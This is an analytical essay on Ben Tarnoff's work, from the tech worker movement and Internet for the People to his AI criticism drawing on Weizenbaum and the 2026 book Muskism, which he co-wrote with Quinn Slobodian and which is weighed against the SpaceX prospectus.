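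The tech worker movement did fade, and Tarnoff told Nelson in 2023 that he was "not convinced" it still existed. Companies had fired some organisers, others had burned out, and Biden's election had cooled people's anger. About a dozen white-collar tech unions had formed, the largest with more than 600 members at The New York Times, but they bargained over pay and remote work and had little room to ask what a company should build. Nathan Schneider, writing for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, gives the organisers more credit, arguing that their power helped provoke tech leaders' later turn to Trump. Tan and Redwine (2026), in *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*, still write about it as a living movement. Both are organisers, and Tarnoff had relied on Tan's count of protests in 2020.

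### *Voices from the Valley*

Tarnoff and Weigel published *Voices from the Valley* in October 2020. It is a short book of interviews. The speakers are anonymous, as they often were in Logic, and include a start-up founder, a data scientist, a publicist and a cook who makes lunch for a tech company's staff. Jacobin's reviewer saw the interviews as preliminary answers to the questions the protests had raised about who these workers were and what the companies' press releases had left out.

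A handful of interviews cannot establish how common a complaint is, or whether cooks in general resent engineers. The people who agree to talk to two left-wing editors are also unlikely to be typical. But one cook's account is enough to show that a description of the industry that leaves out cooks is incomplete. Tarnoff's claim that engineers learned to think of themselves as workers needs more evidence than this. A survey of the same employees before and after 2016 would be a better test, but neither the book nor the 2020 essay includes one.

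### *Internet for the People*: the pipes

In *Internet for the People* (2022), Tarnoff shifted his focus from tech workers to what tech companies own. Eduardo Maia (2023), reviewing it for the journal tripleC, quotes its thesis that "the Internet is broken because the Internet is a business". Tarnoff divides the internet into "pipes" (the cables and other equipment that carry data) and the websites and apps that run on them. He opens the book beside MAREA, a cable at the bottom of the Atlantic, because he wanted readers to find the internet strange.

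The Pentagon paid for the internet's basic rules in the 1970s. Tarnoff told Laczó (2022) in *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?* that it wanted small computers in the field, perhaps in a jeep in Vietnam, to communicate with mainframes in Virginia. By about 1990 a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation, ran the network, mostly for university researchers. The government had always meant to give it to business eventually. But demand grew quickly, and in 1995 the agency handed it over without asking for payment, setting conditions or keeping any part for the public. Maia explains that the handover was easy because the government had been leasing lines from contractors who already owned them.

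Tarnoff disputes the telecom companies' claim that only private ownership could bring the internet to everyone, calling it a false choice. Senator Daniel Inouye had proposed a bill to reserve up to 20 percent of telecom capacity for public uses. Libraries and similar institutions would have had free access and money to make their own programmes. American radio and television already set aside some frequencies in this way. Lobbyists defeated the bill, and few people noticed. Tarnoff told Harloe (2023) that privatization came to seem natural because the network was already in private hands by the time most people got online.

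Inouye's bill shows that someone had thought of an alternative, but not that it could have succeeded. Tarnoff concedes as much when he says that such proposals failed because they lacked mass support. The bill would also have left four-fifths of capacity to the companies. The public share might have given the internet something like public television, but it is hard to see how that alone would have stopped Google or Facebook.

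Tarnoff blames private ownership of internet networks for slow and expensive service. He cites a 2018 finding by Microsoft researchers that more than 162 million Americans did not use the internet at broadband speeds. The figure includes people who could get broadband but don't pay for it, so it supports his complaint about prices as well as his complaint about missing cables. He considers this a failure of democracy, which he defines as people having both the resources to run their own lives and a say in the decisions that affect them. People without a good connection lack one of those resources, and Comcast's customers have no vote on where it lays cable.

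His remedy is the community network, which belongs to a town or to the people who use it. The United States had more than 900 of them when he wrote, and he says they tend to offer better service at lower cost. Some are rural electric cooperatives, which must hold regular board elections to keep their tax exemption.

The best-known city-owned network is the fibre network in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The city's public electricity utility, EPB, runs it, and a $111 million federal grant paid for part of it, according to Logic. EPB had around 170,000 homes and businesses to connect, so the grant came to about $650 for each. EPB also had poles, repair crews and a billing department before it sold internet service. A city without its own utility would have to buy or rent these, so Chattanooga shows that public ownership can work but is a poor guide to what it would cost elsewhere.

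Tarnoff answers the objection about cost by pointing out that the public already subsidises private companies and gets poor service in return. That is a fair reply over the long run, but a town still has to find the money before it has any subscribers. He answers the concern about state surveillance by arguing that private ownership has not prevented spying, censorship or shutdowns. He says governments always have power over network infrastructure, and what matters is how they use it. This argument is stronger for cables than for social networks, where a public owner would also have to decide which posts to remove.

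### Online malls and deprivatization

After companies took over the pipes, businesses still had to work out how to make money from what people did online, and most dot-com firms had not done so by the crash of 2000–2001. The companies that succeeded afterwards did so by using data. Tarnoff dislikes calling them "platforms" because the word suggests something open and neutral. He prefers "online malls", an idea he takes from the scholar Jathan Sadowski. A shopping mall is private property where people shop or meet friends under the owner's rules, and the owner collects rent. Uber similarly takes a fee for each ride, but online malls also collect data on everything that happens inside them. Google uses this data to sell advertising, and Uber uses it to manage drivers.

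He does not think these systems are all-powerful. He draws on Tim Hwang's *Subprime Attention Crisis* to argue that online advertising is often ineffective and badly overpriced, and he faults Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, for sometimes implying that Mark Zuckerberg had built a mind-control machine. "Much of the software simply does not work," he told Laczó. In his view, the harm is inequality. Uber drives down pay in what used to be a lower-middle-class job, and Facebook amplifies the political right because provocative posts keep people on the site.

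This is why he thinks antitrust law falls short. The New Brandeisians, reformers including Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, want to break up the largest companies and make markets competitive again. Tarnoff supports the break-ups but says "the problem is the market itself". Facebook learned to maximise engagement when it was a start-up fighting for users, so a dozen competing Facebooks would have the same reason to promote inflammatory posts. He has even less faith in European regulation. He told Hendrix that EU law lets people take their data out of Facebook but gives them nowhere to put it.

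The example shows that competition alone is not enough, though it could still help. Early Facebook users who disliked what they saw could leave only by losing touch with their friends. If the law required rival networks to exchange messages, as phone companies do, people could move to a calmer network and stay in touch. Tarnoff wants this rule, which reformers call interoperability. His disagreement with the New Brandeisians is over who should own the rival networks.

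Tarnoff would begin deprivatizing the malls with the reformers' tools of interoperability, break-ups and bans on mergers. Governments would then help publicly and cooperatively owned services grow until they could take over the space. He compares this to plants and animals moving into a dead shopping mall. He wants social media to become a network of small networks, with librarians among the curators. He thinks a worker-owned copy of Uber would be a step forward but not enough, because it would keep the old design.

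Maia admired the book but doubted that the librarians could keep up with an internet this large and fast. He also thought relying on a state that had helped cause the problem was a mistake, though Tarnoff distinguishes public ownership from state ownership. When pressed for detail, Tarnoff replies that people can discover the shape of a democratic internet only through a democratic process. That is a reasonable answer about details, but a network for hundreds of millions of people needs a way to pay for servers and handle abuse from its first day, and Tarnoff does not work one out.

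Maia also asked why a cooperative may reuse the existing pipes but not copy the existing platforms. A decent answer, which Tarnoff should have spelled out, is that a cable carries whatever its new owners send through it, while Uber's software contains decisions about which workers get jobs and how closely to watch them. The new owners would have to rewrite those decisions.

Tarnoff returned to this difficulty in The Drift, where he wrote about a Scandinavian project called UTOPIA. A printers' union brought typographers and computer scientists together to design a newspaper production system that would improve printers' jobs instead of eliminating them. They made prototypes out of cardboard and plywood, but the newspaper that had agreed to install the system refused to cooperate, and nobody built it.

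## Writing on artificial intelligence and Elon Musk, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after *Internet for the People* came out, and Tarnoff turned to writing about artificial intelligence. He began with its history, publishing a long essay in The Guardian in July 2023 about Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the first chatbot in the 1960s and later became one of the field's harshest critics.

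### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum's program, ELIZA, played a psychotherapist. The user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter, and the program searched it for a keyword such as "I" or "you" and applied a rule for that word. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, one rule turned "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" was. If no rule fitted, the program typed a stock phrase like "please go on". Weizenbaum picked a therapist because a therapist can keep up a conversation without knowing anything about the outside world, though he said in 1984 that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender.

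Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. It was very hard to convince other users that the program was not human. In August 2023 Tarnoff told Paris Marx in a podcast interview, *AI Criticism Has a Decades-Long History*, that these people were doing something like what psychoanalysts call transference, in which a patient brings feelings about people from the past to the analyst. He doesn't think they were stupid. He also pointed out that Weizenbaum at first thought the illusion could be useful, because people who feel understood keep talking and a program might learn something from what they say.

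The experts bothered Weizenbaum more. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist and a friend, wanted to automate therapy, and in 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum took ten years to work out fully what was wrong with this. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people and machines differ in kind. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* quotes his line "Computers and men are not species of the same genus." He also argued that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. A machine may calculate, because calculation follows a quantitative procedure. But therapists and judges need judgment, which rests on values that people acquire by growing up among other people.

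John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent". He replied that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. This is a serious objection, because if a depressed man recovers after talking to a program, it is hard to see why he should have been denied it just because the program never had a childhood. McCarthy's reply works less well for computer judges, because a defendant is owed a sentence from somebody who can answer for it, which even a more accurate machine could not do.

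Tarnoff sides with Weizenbaum and on one point goes further. Weizenbaum wrote that, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", which leaves open the possibility that somebody will learn how. Tarnoff told Paris Marx that software "never could" do a therapist's job, however complex it became, because it cannot have human experiences. Even so, many people now use chatbots for emotional support. Smithsonian magazine cites a 2025 study in which more than half of teenagers regularly used AI companions.

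This doesn't refute Tarnoff, since his argument is about what a machine is and not how well it performs. But for the same reason his argument cannot tell anyone whether a chatbot will help or harm a particular patient. Only trials can do that. He is on firmer ground when he says that software should not have such power over people. He compares computers to friendly Martians, whom everyone would like to meet but nobody would ask to be a judge or to look after the nuclear codes. (A Martian with a good record of curing depression would presumably find patients.)

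Tarnoff also took up Weizenbaum's claim that the computer revolution was really a counter-revolution, an idea he finds attractive but struggles with. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that computers had arrived just in time to prop up institutions that might otherwise have had to change. In Tarnoff's reading, Weizenbaum also thought computers encourage people to look for efficient means and forget to ask about ends. Weizenbaum's example came from the Vietnam War protests at MIT, when somebody proposed telephone hotlines between the students and the administration, although the two sides could already hear each other and disagreed because they wanted different things. Tarnoff sees AI as partly an ideology of this kind, the belief that computers can, should and eventually will do everything people do, only better.

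### What AI is for and who gains

In October 2023, The Nation published Tarnoff's review of a history of data by Chris Wiggins and Matthew L. Jones. In the review, *How Everything Became Data*, Tarnoff (2023) described what people call artificial intelligence as "inference, albeit on an industrial scale". Companies use it to predict what consumers, borrowers and workers will do, and profit from the predictions.

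Predictions often harm the people they are about, and one of Tarnoff's examples is more than a century old. In the late nineteenth century the Prudential insurance company hired a statistician, Frederick Hoffman, who took the higher death rate of Black Americans as proof of biological inferiority. He concluded that they should pay more for life insurance or be refused it. When an uninsured breadwinner died, the family became poorer, and poverty was one reason Black people died younger. Hoffman's prediction was therefore partly self-fulfilling. Tarnoff sees the same feedback loop in policing software, which sends officers to the neighbourhoods where officers have already recorded the most crime.

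His main complaint about Wiggins and Jones was that they treated this history too much as a series of choices. He argued that people choose within limits set by capitalism and empire, so regulation and antitrust law will not be enough, and reformers need to build new structures. He saw signs of these in community broadband networks, which he had already championed in his case for deprivatization. He also pointed to truckers who smash their employers' electronic monitors with mallets, though they have a real grievance but are not building a new structure by doing this.

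Tarnoff had asked who owns data in *The Data Is Ours!*, and by September 2023 he was also asking who prepares it. In Tarnoff and Nelson's *A Marx for All Seasons*, he said that people must sort and label the training data for AI systems and check the systems' output, mostly for poor pay. That May, more than 150 such workers in Nairobi, some of whom had helped to make ChatGPT, had voted to form a union. Tarnoff also granted that generative AI had obvious uses, unlike cryptocurrency, which in his view never became more than a casino.

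His most substantial essay on the subject is *The Labor Theory of AI* (2025), a review of *The Eye of the Master* by the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli. Pasquinelli believes that AI is the latest in a long line of efforts to increase the power of the boss that began with Charles Babbage. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had broken the work of making logarithmic tables into additions and subtractions so simple that menial clerks could do them. Babbage saw that a machine could replace the clerks, and in 1819 he began to design one.

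Tarnoff agrees that employers use computers to control workers, for instance with scheduling software that gives shop staff unpredictable hours. But he rejects Pasquinelli's thesis that computers exist for this purpose. Babbage's engines never worked as designed. Governments paid for the computers of the 1940s to break codes, aim artillery and build a hydrogen bomb, and business adopted the machines afterwards. Tarnoff is right, and he deserves some credit for rejecting a thesis that would have suited his politics. In March 2025 the firms that sold chips and computing power were clearly making money from AI, but he thought it too soon to know whether their customers would.

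The essay also returns to Friedrich Hayek. In 2018 Tarnoff had thought that data made Hayek's case against economic planning obsolete. Here he notes that Hayek influenced neural networks, the brain-like programs behind ChatGPT, and would have enjoyed how they turned out. They learn from the unplanned writing of millions of people, and nobody can say exactly how they reach an answer. Tarnoff doesn't mention his earlier view, but it is hard to reconcile with this one. A planner who relied on such a system might make good forecasts and still be unable to explain the plan to voters.

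Tarnoff compared the researchers who try to explain AI systems to priests reading the entrails of sheep. The comparison is unfair because researchers can alter part of a network and check whether its answer changes as predicted. But he was right that their explanations remain partial.

Tarnoff has been brief and mostly dismissive about warnings of AI catastrophe. He praised Wiggins and Jones for resisting "catastrophism" as well as triumphalism. In September 2023 he doubted that ChatGPT and similar products were a sign that a superintelligence would arrive soon. A few months later he remarked that Musk's great fear, AI run amok, had been a staple of science fiction since the genre began. That does not make the fear unfounded, since journeys to the Moon were also a staple of science fiction before people made them. His doubt about timing was reasonable in 2023 but needs a new defence now.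 By late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2025 Tarnoff wrote that nobody can see inside these systems, and he used this to make a point about bosses, who cannot see inside them either. Other people give the same fact as one of their main reasons for fearing AI.

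### From Isaacson's Musk to *Muskism*

Tarnoff first wrote about Musk at length in January 2024, in a review of Walter Isaacson's authorised biography for The New York Review of Books. He thought Musk and Steve Jobs stood for different kinds of capitalism, though Isaacson wanted Musk to resemble Jobs. Jobs cared about every detail of a product's design but never visited his factories in China. Soon after starting SpaceX in 2002, Musk found that making parts was cheaper than buying them, and within a few years the company made 70 percent of its rocket components itself. He built a factory in Nevada to supply Tesla with batteries, then used it to make batteries for homes and bought a company that installed the solar panels to charge them.

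Economists call this vertical integration, in which one firm carries out successive stages of production instead of buying from suppliers. Henry Ford had worked this way, and Tarnoff called Fordism the foundation of Musk's business model. He considered Musk unoriginal as a futurist but inspired at cutting costs, someone who sees four bolts going into a chassis and asks whether two would do. He also thought Musk was extremely good at persuading investors that he is a genius. Tarnoff criticized Isaacson for listing 129 interviews, none with an assembly-line worker, even though Tesla's factories had a record of injuries.

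Much of the review, however, is about Musk's psychology: his bullying father, his wish to dominate and his depressions. Tarnoff and Quinn Slobodian's *Muskism: A Guide for the Perplexed*, published by Harper in April 2026, takes a different approach. Penguin's description of the book presents Musk as an "avatar" of a wider system and his life as "one long improvisation".

The book also uses "Fordism" more broadly than Tarnoff did in 2024, to mean a social bargain rather than a way of running factories. *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them* (Barrett, 2026) quotes its claim that Ford "rewrote the social contract with a promise of rising living standards for all". Musk instead offers protection in an unstable world. States and individuals are supposed to become more self-reliant by using his infrastructure. Barrett at first wondered whether anyone needed another book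 about Musk, but thought this comparison was the book's most valuable insight. The comparison is a good one, partly because it shows the catch in Musk's offer. A family that had paid off its Ford could drive it without Ford's approval, but an army that uses Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, needs Musk to keep it switched on.

In *Muskism*, Slobodian and Tarnoff begin with Musk's childhood in apartheid South Africa. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, the community that Musk wants to protect is "a white, European West, garrisoned by superior technology", and the means include mass deportation and "ideologically cleansed AI models". Apartheid South Africa was also a white society that armed itself against its neighbours and most of its own people, so the resemblance is real. It is harder to establish that Musk got his politics there, since many white South Africans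 his age came away with different ones.

### The SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026. That day, the political scientist Henry Farrell used its prospectus to explain the book in *What would Muskism be without Musk?* (Farrell 2026). In the prospectus, SpaceX calls itself a "vertically integrated innovation engine" and promises satellite communications, a "truth-seeking" AI that runs on solar power, a base on the Moon and cities on other planets. The glossary includes "Kardashev II Civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. Farrell finds both halves of Muskism in the prospectus, a way of making things and a way of selling the future.

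In the 2000s most high-tech firms separated design from manufacturing and spread production over many contractors. Slobodian and Tarnoff describe Musk's factory, by contrast, as an "enclave". Farrell stresses that this approach had political as well as engineering advantages. Tesla's factories in Texas, Shanghai and Berlin gave it a foothold in each major power bloc and left it better protected than many competitors from disputes between the blocs.

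SpaceX built its enclave inside the American state. It used lawsuits and influential friends to win contracts in a market that a few big defence companies had dominated, then sharply cut the cost of launches. This made Starlink possible, and armies came to rely on it. Colin Kahl, an undersecretary of defense, had to plead with Musk personally to let Ukraine use the service. Slobodian and Tarnoff admit that the savings were real, but object that the state gave up so much sovereignty that it had to "buy it back in increments from a corporation".

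Musk, a man with strong political opinions, controls a service that has no close substitute. Governments depended on military contractors long before him, but Boeing's chief executive could not have decided by himself whether an ally's army would have communications in a given week.

Farrell calls Musk's stories about the future a promissory note that he can turn into financial and political capital in the present. Investors who believe the story about Mars buy shares, their money pays for rockets, and each successful launch makes the story more believable. The critic Phil Jones, whom Slobodian and Tarnoff quote, compares this to the Soviet Union's promise of a radiant future that was always a decade away. The comparison fits the promised cities on other planets, though the rockets do fly.

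The stories also need an audience, which Slobodian and Tarnoff connect to the joining of people and machines. Musk advocates joining them literally, and owns a company that makes brain implants, but Slobodian and Tarnoff are also interested in the feedback loop between a man and his social media feed. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. By 2024 he was posting 60 times a day on average, and sometimes 40 times in an hour, according to Aaron Timms in The New Republic's *Elon Musk's Cyborg Turn Points to a Grim Future*. Timms argues that real power now comes from being the centre of attention, so Musk's trolling is part of his economic vision. In Slobodian and Tarnoff's words, "trolling is infrastructure". Farrell traces the habit partly to Dogecoin, a joke cryptocurrency that was worth only what people thought it was worth and that Musk promoted half in mockery. In Farrell's reading,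 Musk was trying to dominate the attention economy when he became absorbed in it himself.

Musk spent at least $291 million on Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, by Barrett's figures, and the next year his Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, moved into federal agencies. Jennifer Szalai of The New York Times, in an extract in Book Marks' *Muskism*, found the account of those months surreal until she remembered that it had all happened. Review of Democracy's *Musk Does Not Want to Challenge the State* (2026) says in its headline that he wants to own the state. DOGE is the best evidence for this claim, because a libertarian would have cut the agencies and left, while Musk's companies kept selling to them.

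### An economic order or one man?

Reviewers disagree about whether Muskism deserves to be called an "-ism". The reviewer in the United States Studies Centre's *Why Muskism is not just post-Fordist, it is post-humanist* is suspicious of such words but thinks this one "earns its place". The Financial Times, as quoted by Penguin among the book's praise, says the authors "oversimplify" Muskism. According to Book Marks, Matt McManus, writing in Jacobin, called the book sharp but "more suggestive than revelatory" and wanted it to place Musk in the context of the institutions and the wider political right that had let him flourish.

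The most detailed criticism comes from the left. Assele (2026), in *Capital's Musk*, argues that Slobodian and Tarnoff leave workers too much in the background and make an improvised gamble look like a coherent strategy. In his account, decades of rebellion and mobility among workers pushed companies into subcontracting, and Musk is trying to regain the control that companies lost. This attributes nearly everything to workers and too little to cheap shipping or the end of the Cold War. Assele is more convincing about money. Musk wants independence from financiers, but he can build on this scale only by going to them, as he did when Tesla sold shares to the public. The SpaceX flotation, three weeks after the review, fits this argument very well, because a company that sells self-reliance had to raise money from outside investors.

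According to Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power*, Slobodian's answer is that Muskism is a structural model, not a personality. Tarnoff told Nelson in 2023 that he wanted to look past the personal qualities of a man like Jobs to the forces that made him important, but he warned that writers can become so intoxicated with structural explanations that "human beings vanish from the analysis". The book keeps Musk himself in view, and Workers' Liberty's *Musk and feral Trumpism* (2026) praises it for telling his life well.

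Fordism was an economic order because it did not depend on Ford. Other manufacturers copied his assembly line. Ford fought the United Auto Workers until 1941, when the union won its first contract with his company. The rising wages in the Fordist bargain therefore owed a good deal to a union he had tried to keep out, a point Assele could have made more of. Farrell proposes the same test for Muskism, asking what would be left of it without Musk.

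Governments would still be dependent without Musk. The Pentagon would need SpaceX whoever ran it, and governments already depend in a similar way on Palantir, which analyses data for several of them and has no need of Musk's help. Vertical integration has spread less. Assele points out that Apple and Nike still use networks of scattered contractors, and Palantir does not make rockets or cars. Musk's talent for raising money on a story would be the hardest part to pass on. Another chief executive could describe a city on Mars in a prospectus, but it isn't clear that anyone would invest in it.

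Muskism also lacks a bargain as broad as Ford's. Kirkus Reviews' *Muskism* sums up the contrast as rising fortunes for everyone versus wealth for the few. Ford's workers could hope to buy the cars they made. Musk can offer governments rocket launches and soldiers a satellite signal, but he has much less to offer a warehouse worker, apart from perhaps a feeling of belonging to the garrison. That feeling may win elections for a while, but it is a weak basis for an order that is supposed to last as long as Fordism did. For now, the word "Muskism" describes a new kind of military contractor and its owner better than it describes the economy.
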